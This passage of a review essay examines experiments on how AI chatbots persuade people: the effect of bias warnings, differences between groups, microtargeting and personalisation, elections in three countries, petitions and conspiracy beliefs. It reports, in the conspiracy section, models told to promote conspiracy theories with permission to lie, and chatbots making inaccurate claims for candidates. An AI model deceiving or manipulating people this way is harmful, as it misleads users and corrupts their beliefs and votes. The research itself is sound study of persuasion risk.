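Without a partisan warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The partisan warnings increased this suspicion and reduced persuasion in both parties. The reduction in persuasion was larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), and DiGiuseppe and Robison caution that the party groups were too small for such comparisons. They also found that the warnings' effect on persuasion did not vary significantly with strength of partisanship, dislike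 of the other party, prior trust in AI or knowledge of the topic. These tests were unlikely to detect any variation, because the effect itself was only about a quarter of the change that the conversation produced.

The experiment suggests how a gap between parties could arise even if their supporters are equally open to arguments. Suppose a chatbot moves supporters of both parties by 10 points, and then supporters of one party come to believe that the chatbot is biased against them. If that belief reduces the effect by 28%, they will move by only 7.2 points. Researchers who measured only party would see that group as more resistant, although the difference came from its opinion of the chatbot.

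This result is consistent with the evidence that people weigh their party leader's position separately from an argument. A warning about bias differs from a leader's position because it bears on whether to believe the argument.

Other doubts about the source seem to matter less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. People told that an AI had written the message moved 1.04 points less than people told that a human had, with an interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. A loss of 28% would be 2.7 points, just inside that interval. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) reports that people had less human-like trust in a model with an out-group nationality. They still moved towards its position, and the label had no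 detectable effect on how they behaved in the conversation. People who say they trust a source less are therefore not always harder to persuade. A suspected political motive may reduce persuasion more than an AI or foreign source does, but no experiment cited here compared all three.

### Age, sex, education, ethnicity, religion and party

Few of these experiments report AI's own effect separately for demographic groups. Lin and colleagues did the most detailed analysis, an exploratory study of their election experiments in Canada and Poland. They used a causal forest, a method that repeatedly splits participants by their traits to find where the persuasive effect differs most, then averages many such splits to predict the effect for a given kind of person. The traits included age, income, education, gender, belief in God, political views and trust in AI, plus ethnicity in Canada.

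In Canada, the most important trait was trust in AI, and people with more trust moved further. In Poland it was age, and older people moved less. Lin and colleagues estimated these patterns on participants they had held back from the search for important traits, which guards against some false findings. However, they counted a trait as important if its score was above the average for all traits, so some trait would normally qualify even if none made a real difference. The most important trait also differed between the countries. The results justify testing trust and age in new experiments, but they don't establish that older people are generally harder to persuade.

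Trust in AI isn't a fixed feature of a group either. People who trust AI may use it more, know more about it, or differ in unmeasured ways. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues found larger effects among the heaviest users of their chatbot and among people who had reported moderate use of AI beforehand. But most differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the average effect was so small that the experiment could have detected only very large relative differences.

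There is more evidence on party, but neither Bai and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues randomly assigned supporters of each party to hear either side of the same issue. Their results therefore can't separate how persuadable each group is from the strength of the arguments it heard.

Even a large sample may not show whether persuasion differs by ethnicity. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the 12,988 participants were 61% female and 69% white, with an average age of about 39. The roughly 4,000 participants who were not white are enough for a useful comparison with those who were. But they come from groups that may have little in common politically, and an average across them could hide large differences. The researchers report effects by issue, side, model and prompt, not by ethnicity, age or sex.

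Most samples are much smaller. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had 1,500 British participants, with quotas for sex, age and party. The table shows how precise the invented minimum-wage experiment would be for some of these groups if it used the same participants, put half of each group in the control condition and included an earlier opinion question. Each figure is half the width of the 95% interval, in points on a 0–100 scale.

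| Group | Participants | Effect within the group | Difference from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 772 | ±1.5 | ±2.2 |
| Labour supporters | 699 | ±1.6 | ±2.2 |
| Aged 65 or over | 207 | ±3.0 | ±3.2 |
| Reform UK supporters | 204 | ±3.0 | ±3.2 |
| Aged 18–24 | 160 | ±3.4 | ±3.6 |
| Green supporters | 121 | ±3.9 | ±4.0 |
| Non-binary or other gender | 4 | ±21 | ±21 |

If the true effect were 5 points in every group, this experiment would usually show that Green supporters moved in the intended direction. But it could not rule out that they moved only a third as far as everyone else, or well over one and a half times as far. It could establish nothing about the four participants in the last row, because with two people in each condition, even ±21 understates the uncertainty.

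The quotas did not cover ethnicity or religion. A religious minority that makes up 2% of the population would supply about 30 participants, and the interval for its effect would extend nearly 8 points either side of the estimate, too wide to establish even the direction of a 5-point effect. Lin and colleagues measured belief in God, which doesn't distinguish between religions and so can't show whether Catholics respond differently from Muslims. The published results don't show whether AI persuades non-binary people, followers of individual religions or members of most individual ethnic minorities more or less than others. Participants in the contest with human persuaders had to be fluent in English, which leaves out many recent immigrants.

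## Whether fitting messages to groups adds persuasion

Political campaigns collect data on voters to send different messages to different people, a practice called microtargeting. A language model could go further and write a new message for every person. Fitting messages to groups adds persuasion only if different groups respond best to different messages. If younger people are easier to persuade than older people, but the same message works best on both, tailoring the message by age doesn't help.

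### When tailoring can beat a single message

The effect of message m in group g can be split into four parts:

δmg = μ + αm + βg + γmg

Here μ is the average effect over all messages and groups. The message part, αm, is how much better or worse than average the message works across all groups. The group part, βg, is how much more or less than average the group moves across all messages. The interaction, γmg, is the remainder, which is positive when the message's effect in the group exceeds the sum of the other three parts.

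Suppose a campaign has one message about jobs and one about fairness, and half its audience is younger and half older. The average effect is 5 points. The jobs message is 1 point better than average and the fairness message 1 point worse, while younger people move 2 points more than average and older people 2 points less. The interaction between message and age group adds the number of points shown when younger people get the jobs message or older people get the fairness message, and subtracts the same number for the other two pairings.

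| Interaction (points) | Jobs: younger / older | Fairness: younger / older | Jobs message for everyone | Better message for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 / 4 | 6 / 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 / 3.5 | 5.5 / 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 / 2 | 4 / 4 | 6 | 7 |

In the first two rows, tailoring adds nothing because the jobs message is better for both groups, even with the small interaction in the second row. The fairness message is better for older people only in the third row, where tailoring adds 1 point. With two messages and two equal groups, the gain is the size of the interaction minus the size of the message part (here 2 − 1), or zero if the message part is larger.

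The group part doesn't enter this calculation because it raises or lowers the effects of both messages equally within a group, so it can't change which one is better. It is useful only for deciding whom to contact. In the first row, a campaign that can reach only half its audience should choose the younger half, which the jobs message moves by 8 points, but it would make the same choice if the jobs message were its only one.

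Choosing the best single message for everyone can matter more than tailoring messages to groups. In all three rows, the jobs message moves the whole audience by 6 points and the fairness message by 4. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suspects that campaigners lose a good deal of persuasion in choosing a message, because they can't set aside their own reaction to an advertisement when judging how it will affect people unlike them.

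Evidence for parallel persuasion suggests that each message moves every group by about the same amount. If so, microtargeting can gain little by sending different messages to different groups.

An experiment that compares matched with mismatched messages can also detect an interaction between message and group without showing that tailoring is worth doing. In the second row, giving younger people the jobs message and older people the fairness message moves opinion by 5.5 points on average, and swapping the two messages moves it by 4.5. Matching is one point better than mismatching, but giving everyone the jobs message would be better than either.

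### Two early results

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made both comparisons in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their 8,587 American participants first reported ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. In July 2023, GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each arguing for one of four policy stances. Most participants received a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes. Others received a generic message, a message tailored to attributes they didn't have, or no message. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

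| Issue | Generic | Tailored to own attributes | Tailored to wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did slightly worse than generic ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). A rough calculation from that p-value gives a 95% interval from 3.6 points worse to 0.9 better. This rules out a large average benefit from this kind of tailoring but not a small one.

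The results on NATO follow the same pattern as the second row of the invented table. Correctly tailored messages clearly beat wrongly tailored ones, so matching the message to the person mattered, but generic messages beat both. A model that writes for one kind of person may leave out arguments that appeal to nearly everyone. On digital privacy, messages tailored to the wrong attributes worked just as well as those tailored to the right ones, so the match can't explain why both beat the generic message.

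Using more attributes made little difference. Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points (p = 0.20), or about 1 point between one attribute and nine, which could also be chance. No single attribute was more useful than the others. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people, the only significant difference among six traits. Older people might also have moved further with a generic message, so this result alone doesn't show that tailoring is useful for them.

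More worryingly, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements suited their personality. They studied openness to experience, a trait that separates people who seek novelty from those who prefer the familiar. In two studies, 440 and 804 British participants rated how persuasive they found ten real political advertisements from Facebook. A separate model had scored each advertisement for how well it would suit open people. Ratings fell as the mismatch between person and advertisement grew, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.08 for each standard deviation of mismatch.

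Two further studies of about 800 people each tested advertisements that GPT-3 and ChatGPT had rewritten in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The coefficient was −0.01 for GPT-3, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and −0.03 for ChatGPT (95% interval −0.04 to −0.02). Automated tailoring worked, but its effect was smaller than that of the natural variation among real advertisements.

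The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Simchon and colleagues adjust for the openness of both the person and the advertisement, so their mismatch coefficient measures the interaction between the two. No participant saw a version written for everyone, so their studies can't show whether matching would beat the best single advertisement. Hackenburg and Margetts made the corresponding comparison, between messages fitted to a person's right attributes and messages fitted to wrong ones. It also favoured matching, by 1.7 points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

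The studies also measure different outcomes. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an advertisement was, but did not measure their views on its subject before and after. They cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, so the ratings are informative but leave most of the variation in attitudes unexplained. They also calculate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. That figure counts anyone whose rating passes the midpoint of the scale as persuaded, so it does not measure changed opinions or votes. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* also relies on ratings. Personality-matched advertisements scored higher, even when people were warned about targeting.

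A campaign against a policy may benefit from showing people messages that suit them poorly, even if the policy's supporters gain little from tailoring theirs. *Nano targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes an experiment on climate policy in which individually targeted messages had no special persuasive advantage. However, support for climate protection fell more sharply among people who saw messages that researchers had predicted they would dislike.

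### Results without the right comparison

Several other studies seem to show that tailoring works but don't compare tailored messages with equally good generic ones. Noels and colleagues describe work by El Baff and colleagues, who had models rewrite ineffective arguments to suit liberals or conservatives. People rated the new versions as more effective than the originals. But almost any competent rewrite might have improved such weak arguments for everyone, so the message part of the equation could explain the whole improvement.

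The debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues has a similar problem. Noels and colleagues summarise it as showing that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, and significantly more persuasive once it had personal information. Both results compare GPT-4 with people, so they don't show whether the information made it more persuasive, though readers could easily infer that it did. GPT-4's lead over people can be significant in one condition and not in the other even when the two leads are nearly equal. The correct test of tailoring would compare GPT-4 with and without the information.

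Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tested a more ambitious form of tailoring that drew on deep canvassing, in which trained canvassers hold long, non-judgmental conversations about people's experiences and values. Participants filled in a questionnaire on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. GPT-4o then discussed transgender rights with each participant over about six exchanges and framed its arguments around the concern that mattered most to that person.

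The researchers randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to this conversation or to no conversation. Support for transgender rights rose by 0.09 to 0.29 SD, depending on the measure, but much of the gain had faded a week later. About 12% of the treatment group dropped out during the first survey, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If people hostile to transgender rights were the most likely to leave, the estimated effect would be too large, but it remained when Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts in several ways.

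The experiment shows that a tailored conversation can change these attitudes, but not that the tailoring helped. As Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge, they had no generic conversation for comparison. They measured how closely each transcript matched the participant's moral concerns, and found that closer matches went with larger immediate effects. This is suggestive at best, because participants helped shape the conversations, and a sympathetic participant might have made it easier for the model to stay on the planned theme.

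Some evidence also counts against the approach. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing were significantly less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The instructions did not come with a questionnaire about each person's values, so this comparison did not directly test moral matching. But it suggests that a plain instruction to persuade would be a hard baseline for moral matching to beat.

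### Did the models know enough about people?

The results may be weak because the models had poor information. Knowing that someone is a 50-year-old Republican teacher doesn't reveal which argument will persuade them. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may also misrepresent what demographic groups believe, or reduce a varied group to its most common view and produce stereotyped messages. If so, their experiment would understate the potential of tailoring. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with two critics that their result is not conclusive, and repeat that it may be a lower bound on the effect of tailoring.

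In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a longer list of facts about each participant, including party, ideology, marital status, income and city. Their two experiments covered immigration (1,862 Americans) and the place of teachers' political views in schools (1,819). Every persuasive message argued against the participant's own position. The treatments generally moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and customised messages did not clearly outperform generic ones. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

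Argyle and colleagues' analysis of the texts suggests another reason for the result. The customised and generic messages differed in presentation, but when GPT-4o summarised each one in a sentence, the core arguments were largely the same. Argyle and colleagues treat this as a strength because it keeps the quality of the arguments constant, but it also means the experiment mostly tested whether presenting the same case differently helps. A campaign that used a different argument for each person might do better, though GPT-4 evidently didn't produce such arguments when told to tailor its messages.

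The strongest evidence against the objection comes from the British study of 707 issues. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion on the issue and written explanation of it, which is close to what a persuader would most want to know. They used this information in three ways. The simplest was to add it to the model's instructions. They also trained models on past conversations labelled with the same information and nine further facts, such as age, ideology and party. Finally, they had a separate model use all of this information to predict which of several possible replies would persuade the participant most, and the system sent that reply.

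Averaged over all three methods, personalisation increased a persuasive effect of 8.5 percentage points by 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5%. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness added 2.32 points for the open-source models. The benefit of personalisation is probably real but too small for either of the experiments with static messages to have detected reliably, so all three sets of results are compatible with a benefit of around half a point.

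This answers the claim that the models knew only a few demographic facts, but it doesn't show that fitting an argument to a person is useless. Everyone in this comparison had a conversation, so even the models without personal information could respond to what people typed. The 0.43 points measure what knowing about someone in advance added to whatever the model learned during the conversation. The advantage of conversation over static messages may come partly from adjusting to people's replies and partly from the extra information a conversation can hold. Argyle and colleagues also leave open the possibility that customisation would work if the model had some fact about people that is harder to obtain.

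### Choosing among tested advertisements

Researchers can also measure which messages work for whom instead of relying on a model's untested predictions. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) did this with video advertisements, as MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. One set was about the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and the other was about universal basic income. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people watched one advertisement or received only basic information about the policy. The researchers then used a machine-learning model to predict from the results which advertisement would work best for each kind of person.

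In the second phase, more than 5,000 people saw either the advertisement chosen for them, the one that had performed best overall, or one picked at random, while a control group again received only the basic information. Because the choices were tested on new people, advertisements that had done well by luck did not make targeting look more effective than it was.

Targeting by a single attribute, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. Targeting by several attributes added no further benefit, possibly because each additional attribute divides the sample into smaller groups, which makes it harder to tell a real interaction from noise.

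The 70% gain from targeting advertisements and the 5% gain from personalising a chatbot can't be compared directly because the percentages have different bases. If the best overall advertisement moved opinion by 1 point, a 70% gain would be 0.7 points, not far from the chatbot's 0.43. A fixed advertisement may also benefit more from targeting because it can make only one or two arguments, whereas a chatbot can offer many and let people respond to the ones they find convincing.

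The benefit of targeting also varied substantially between immigration and basic income, and Hackenburg and Margetts describe it as specific to the issue. A campaign that had tested targeting on only one of the two policies could have badly misjudged its value for the other. But with only two policies, the difference could be due to the advertisements as much as the issues. One set may have contained more varied appeals, and targeting can add little when all the advertisements make a similar case.

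The effect of tailoring seemed to vary across the four issues Hackenburg and Margetts studied. Tailored messages did 1.7 points better than generic ones on digital privacy, but 0.7 points worse on renewable energy, 2.8 worse on NATO and 4.7 worse on China. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that, if tailoring had the same effect on every issue, chance would produce differences this large in fewer than one in 200 experiments. Support for renewable energy was already so high that no message had much effect, which explains part of the variation. The contrast between privacy and China is harder to explain, because generic messages moved opinion on both.

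The British study's average of 0.43 points may therefore not hold on each of its issues. Personalisation might add about half a point on every issue, or it might add a few points on some and make the model less persuasive on others.

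## From an opinion on one issue to votes, actions and other beliefs

Most of the experiments described so far measured opinions on policies. People who worry about AI persuasion usually worry about other outcomes, such as an election result, a wave of petition signatures or the spread of a false belief. A chatbot that changes opinions on the minimum wage might also cause these, but researchers have to measure each one to find out.

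### Candidates in three elections

Lin and colleagues ran their American experiment before the 2024 presidential election, and tested similar chatbots on 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around the 2025 national elections. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for one of them. They knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study.

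In their main analyses of these elections, Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked with opposing chatbots, with no neutral conversation as a control. The gap between the groups therefore adds together the effects of both chatbots. Half the gap is the average effect of one chatbot, and this is the figure to compare with the effects on policy opinions.

The table shows the full gaps. The last column compares how likely each candidate's supporters said they were to vote after talking with their own side's chatbot and after talking with the other side's.

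| Election | Candidate preference, 0–100 scale (95% interval) | Intended votes (percentage points) | Supporters' likelihood of voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 | Harris 2.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 | Carney 0.5, Poilievre 1.6 |
| Poland | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 | Trzaskowski 4.4, Nawrocki −2.0 |

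Chatbots' effect on candidate preferences in the US, Canada and Poland has the same direction as their effect on policy opinions, but is smaller. One chatbot moved candidate preferences by about 1.4 points on average in the US and 5 points in Canada and Poland, whereas Chen and colleagues found effects of 13 to 14 points on two American policies. People choose candidates based on many policies as well as character and party, so changing someone's mind about one of these may barely change their choice.

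In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare the American result with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Halving the American gaps in intended votes gives an effect of 1.1 to 1.5 points per chatbot, slightly more than their estimate for advertising.

In the US, the chatbots changed preferences mainly among a candidate's opponents, and the gap between the two chatbots was wider among people who initially leaned towards Trump. The gap was about 3.7 points for someone one standard deviation more pro-Trump than average, and 2.1 points for someone one standard deviation more pro-Harris. In Canada and Poland, the gap did not clearly vary with people's initial preference.

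Even within one election, the effect on one outcome is a poor guide to the effect on another. Canadians' preferences moved more than three times as far as Americans', yet the gaps in likelihood of voting in Canada, and among Nawrocki's supporters in Poland, could easily be due to chance. Most people in all three countries had already put their chance of voting at or near 100%, which left little room for an increase.

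### A ballot measure in Massachusetts

Lin and colleagues also studied about 500 people's views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. Strong opponents and strong supporters either heard arguments against their own view or joined a control group. Arguments for the measure raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points (6.0 to 23.7), and arguments against it lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to hear arguments for or against the measure, which produced a 22.7-point gap in support between the two groups, or about 11 points per side.

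These effects resemble those on policy opinions, which makes sense because a vote on a ballot measure is a vote on a policy. The effects may therefore depend on whether people are judging a policy or a candidate, rather than on whether they are giving an opinion or voting. But psychedelics were also much less familiar than Trump, which could explain the difference instead, and one ballot measure isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

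Opponents moved further than supporters, although with only 99 strong opponents the difference is barely distinguishable from zero. In the basic income experiment, supporters moved further. The results show no sign that people on one side of a proposal are always easier to persuade.

### Why Canada and Poland differ from the US

Chance can't explain why the American gap in candidate preference was so much smaller. American preferences may have been more settled. A statistical model based mainly on people's first answers accounts for 94% of the variation in their final answers in the US, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland.

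The conversations also differed. Half of the American ones were about the candidates' personalities and produced a gap of about 1.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the half about policies. In Canada and Poland, the standard conversation was about the policy issue the participant had named as most important. Topic can explain only part of the difference, since even the American policy conversations produced less than half the Canadian gap. The later experiments could also use newer models.

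Americans also knew their candidates unusually well. Trump had already been president and Harris was vice-president, whereas Mark Carney had led his party for less than two months and Karol Nawrocki had never held elected office. But chatbots arguing for the newcomers did no better than those arguing for their rivals, as they should have if unfamiliarity explained the difference between countries. Preferences moved by 4.6 points towards Carney and 5.2 towards his established rival, and by 5.2 points towards each of the Polish candidates. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a chatbot can promote a familiar candidate by criticising an unfamiliar one.

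Three national elections are too few to settle the question. Any difference between the American election and the other two could explain the results equally well, including the party system, the length of the campaign or the year. The Massachusetts measure adds a fourth contest but rules out only the simplest explanation, that Americans are hard to persuade. Canada and Poland have different languages and electoral systems, yet the gap was almost the same in both. Those differences may not matter much, or their effects may happen to cancel out.

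In both Canada and Poland, when the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank, from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, yet in Canada and Poland they were about as persuasive as the opposing chatbots.

In Poland, Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points towards the other candidate after talking to a pro-Nawrocki chatbot that avoided facts. Lin and colleagues attribute this shift to the conversation. But it is a before-and-after change, and people who start near one end of a scale tend to answer closer to the middle the second time anyway.

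### A month later

Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again more than a month later. They estimated that 34% of the immediate change in candidate preference remained, or 25% if the 16% who did not return had gone back to their original views. Vargiu and Nai see the fact that roughly a third of the effect persisted as evidence against the criticism that such shifts are fleeting.

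The estimate is less reliable than it looks. It comes from a regression that predicts each person's later change from their immediate change, adjusting for their first answer. Survey answers contain noise, so a second answer helps to predict a third even if nobody has changed their mind. If nobody were persuaded and each pair of answers had a correlation of 0.9, the regression would still estimate that 47% (0.9/1.9) of the change had persisted. Lin and colleagues tested their method with simulations, but these assumed that the first two answers measured opinion without error.

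Comparing the two randomly assigned groups again avoids this problem. By that method, 26% of the original gap in candidate preference remained, but the remaining gap was no longer distinguishable from zero. The gap in intended votes for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points (0.4 to 5.5), while the gap for Trump had disappeared. The evidence that effects last is therefore weaker for candidates than for the British policy stances, where about 40% of the effect remained after a month.

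### Petitions and donations

Saying that one would vote for a candidate takes no effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which British participants could sign a real petition. After a conversation averaging seven minutes, they could open a separate website and sign with their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed. The control group talked about a neutral subject, such as recycling, and had the same opportunity to sign.

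In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, the conversations raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organisation an extra 8 pence on average from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. When they could redirect the money they had raised to another charity, the share who kept it with the organisation was 11.3 points higher than in the control group. The second experiment, with 9,950 participants in March 2026, raised signing by 19.7 points. The models, instructions and two of the petitions had changed, and any of these could explain the larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that chatbots also raised more for charity than professional canvassers.

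The chatbots therefore changed both attitudes and actions on average. But that is usually not enough to justify using attitude change as a stand-in for behaviour. For example, a company can use it to judge which of two models is more dangerous only if the model that changes attitudes more also produces more action.

The researchers compared the effect on support for a petition with the effect on signing it across experimental conditions. The first experiment had 15 conditions, five models with three types of instructions each, and the second had eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

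With so few conditions, both figures are imprecise. A rough calculation gives 95% intervals from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderate correlation remains possible. Noise in each condition's estimate also pulls the correlation towards zero.

The comparison of instructions is more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, which let the model combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. Someone choosing a strategy by its effect on attitudes would probably have missed better ones for gathering signatures.

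The effects on attitudes and on signing may differ because they occur in different people. Effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and effects on signing among those who did. Supporters can sign without changing their opinion, and sceptics can become less sceptical without being ready to sign. The researchers checked whether the pattern arose because supporters could not score any higher on the attitude scale, and concluded that it did not.

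The correlations are also limited because they compare models and instructions, not issues. The issues on which opinion moves most may still be the ones on which people are most ready to act. The published data could give a first indication of whether they are, but each experiment included only eight petitions.

### Leaving out one issue at a time

With eight petitions, one unusually effective cause could produce much of the average effect. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis of the second experiment with each petition left out in turn. The main results held each time, so they do not depend on any single petition.

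In the first experiment, participants could click a screen up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation. Those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot made 2.3 more clicks on average (p = 0.015), but the effect was no longer statistically significant in a similar check that excluded the petition on child poverty.

That doesn't mean child poverty accounts for the whole effect. If the petitions had equal numbers of participants, leaving one out would widen the interval by about 7%. A fall in the estimate from 2.3 clicks to just below 2.0 would then be enough to make it statistically non-significant. The estimate would fall that far if the effect on the child poverty petition were about 4.5 clicks, twice the average.

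Leaving out one issue at a time shows whether the average depends on a single petition, but it can't show what would happen with a new one. The statistical model allows the petitions to differ in how many people sign without persuasion, but not in how much persuasion adds. Its intervals therefore describe only these eight petitions, for the reason Clifford and Rainey give. Most of the causes, such as letting asylum seekers work or scrapping a limit on benefits for larger families, appeal more to the left, so the experiments provide little evidence about petitions that appeal to the right.

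### Conspiracy theories

Beliefs about facts might respond differently from opinions about policy, because evidence can show that a factual belief is wrong. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) began this line of research in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a study of 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

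Participants chose the theories themselves, so the results cover far more topics than an experiment on one theory would. But this differs from sampling topics, because popular theories count for more in the average and each person discussed only a theory they already believed.

Facts seem to be essential here too. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared the standard conversation with several altered versions, and only the version without facts was clearly less effective. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the model gave facts and counterarguments without any instruction to persuade, and by 9.1 points when participants knew that it would try to persuade them. Neither of these versions differed detectably from the standard one. Both figures are before-and-after changes, not effects measured against a control group.

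The importance of facts therefore extends from policy opinions to candidates and conspiracy theories, but apparently not to signing petitions.

Chatbots can both correct false beliefs and spread them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told models either to argue against the theory or to argue for it, with permission to lie. The models substantially changed average belief in both directions. Arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective, though it produced more of the very large changes. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracies, and one newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

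Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against the theory greatly improved these posts, while arguments for it had little effect on them. As with the petitions, changes in people's beliefs did not reliably predict what they did, although writing a mock post is much less like real behaviour than signing a petition is.

### Beliefs that nobody discussed

Arguments about one belief can also change a person's other beliefs that were never discussed. In the 2024 experiments, the conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories unrelated to the one discussed. People may have become more suspicious of conspiracy theories in general, learned to ask for better evidence, or noticed which answers the researchers seemed to want. Comparison with the control group can't rule out this last possibility, because only the treatment group heard a conspiracy theory criticised.

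Attitudes towards a group of people may shift in the same way. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that conversations about such theories also made people's views of Jews more favourable. The ADL, an American organisation against antisemitism, supported the study. Belief in these theories is closely related to views of Jews, so the effect generalises less far here than when it spreads from one conspiracy theory to an unrelated one.

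In the Massachusetts experiment, Lin and colleagues asked participants for their opinions on other drug policies before and after the conversation about psychedelics. The table shows the effects in points, with an asterisk where the 95% interval includes zero.

| Opinion | Strong opponents who heard arguments for | Others: gap between arguments for and against | Strong supporters who heard arguments against |
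|---|---|---|---|
| The ballot measure | +14.8 | 22.7 | −5.6 |
| Legalising psychedelics | +17.2 | 16.1 | −5.1 |
| Legalising drugs in general | +7.6 | 8.9 | −4.1 |
| Legalising synthetic drugs | +3.1* | 5.3 | −3.0* |
| Legalising cannabis | −1.3* | 2.6* | +1.7* |
| State or federal control | +0.8* | 0.0* | −1.2* |

The effect was weaker on questions less closely related to psychedelics. In the middle group, the gap was about 40% as large on drugs in general as on the ballot measure, and about a quarter as large on synthetic drugs. Part of the gap on drugs in general may not be spillover, since that category includes psychedelics. After adjustment for the number of tests, the effects on drugs in general and synthetic drugs remained significant only in the middle group.

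Surprisingly, opinion on cannabis did not clearly move. Massachusetts had already legalised it, so people may have had firmer views. But the interval in the middle group runs from −0.8 to 6.1 points, so the true effect could be as large as the one on synthetic drugs. All the other policies concerned drugs, so the experiment can't show whether an argument about psychedelics would affect opinions on unrelated issues such as taxation.

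The election experiments tested whether persuasion about a candidate also changed feelings towards the candidate's party or voters. Canadians who had talked with the chatbot for Carney felt 2.2 points warmer towards the Liberals than those who had talked with the opposing chatbot, and the corresponding gap for the Conservatives was 3.9 points. In Poland, feelings towards each candidate's voters differed by about 5 points between the two groups. In the United States, the gaps in feelings towards the parties were close to zero, but a small spillover would be hard to detect there. If the spillover were the same share of the candidate effect as in Canada, the gaps would be only 0.6 to 1.1 points, and the intervals around the American estimates extend to about 0.9 points for the Democrats and 1.2 for the Republicans.

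## From paid experiments to ordinary use

Nearly every experiment described so far guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place, so the results measure the effect of having one. In ordinary use, the effect of a persuasive chatbot also depends on how often the issue comes up.

### Getting people to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments measure acceptance. To see how hard it is to get people to receive a message, the researchers bought a Meta advertisement offering $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Survey companies can supply more willing participants, but Prolific, which supplied them for these experiments, has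 only about 110,000 active users in the United States. The researchers calculate that persuasive conversations with all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

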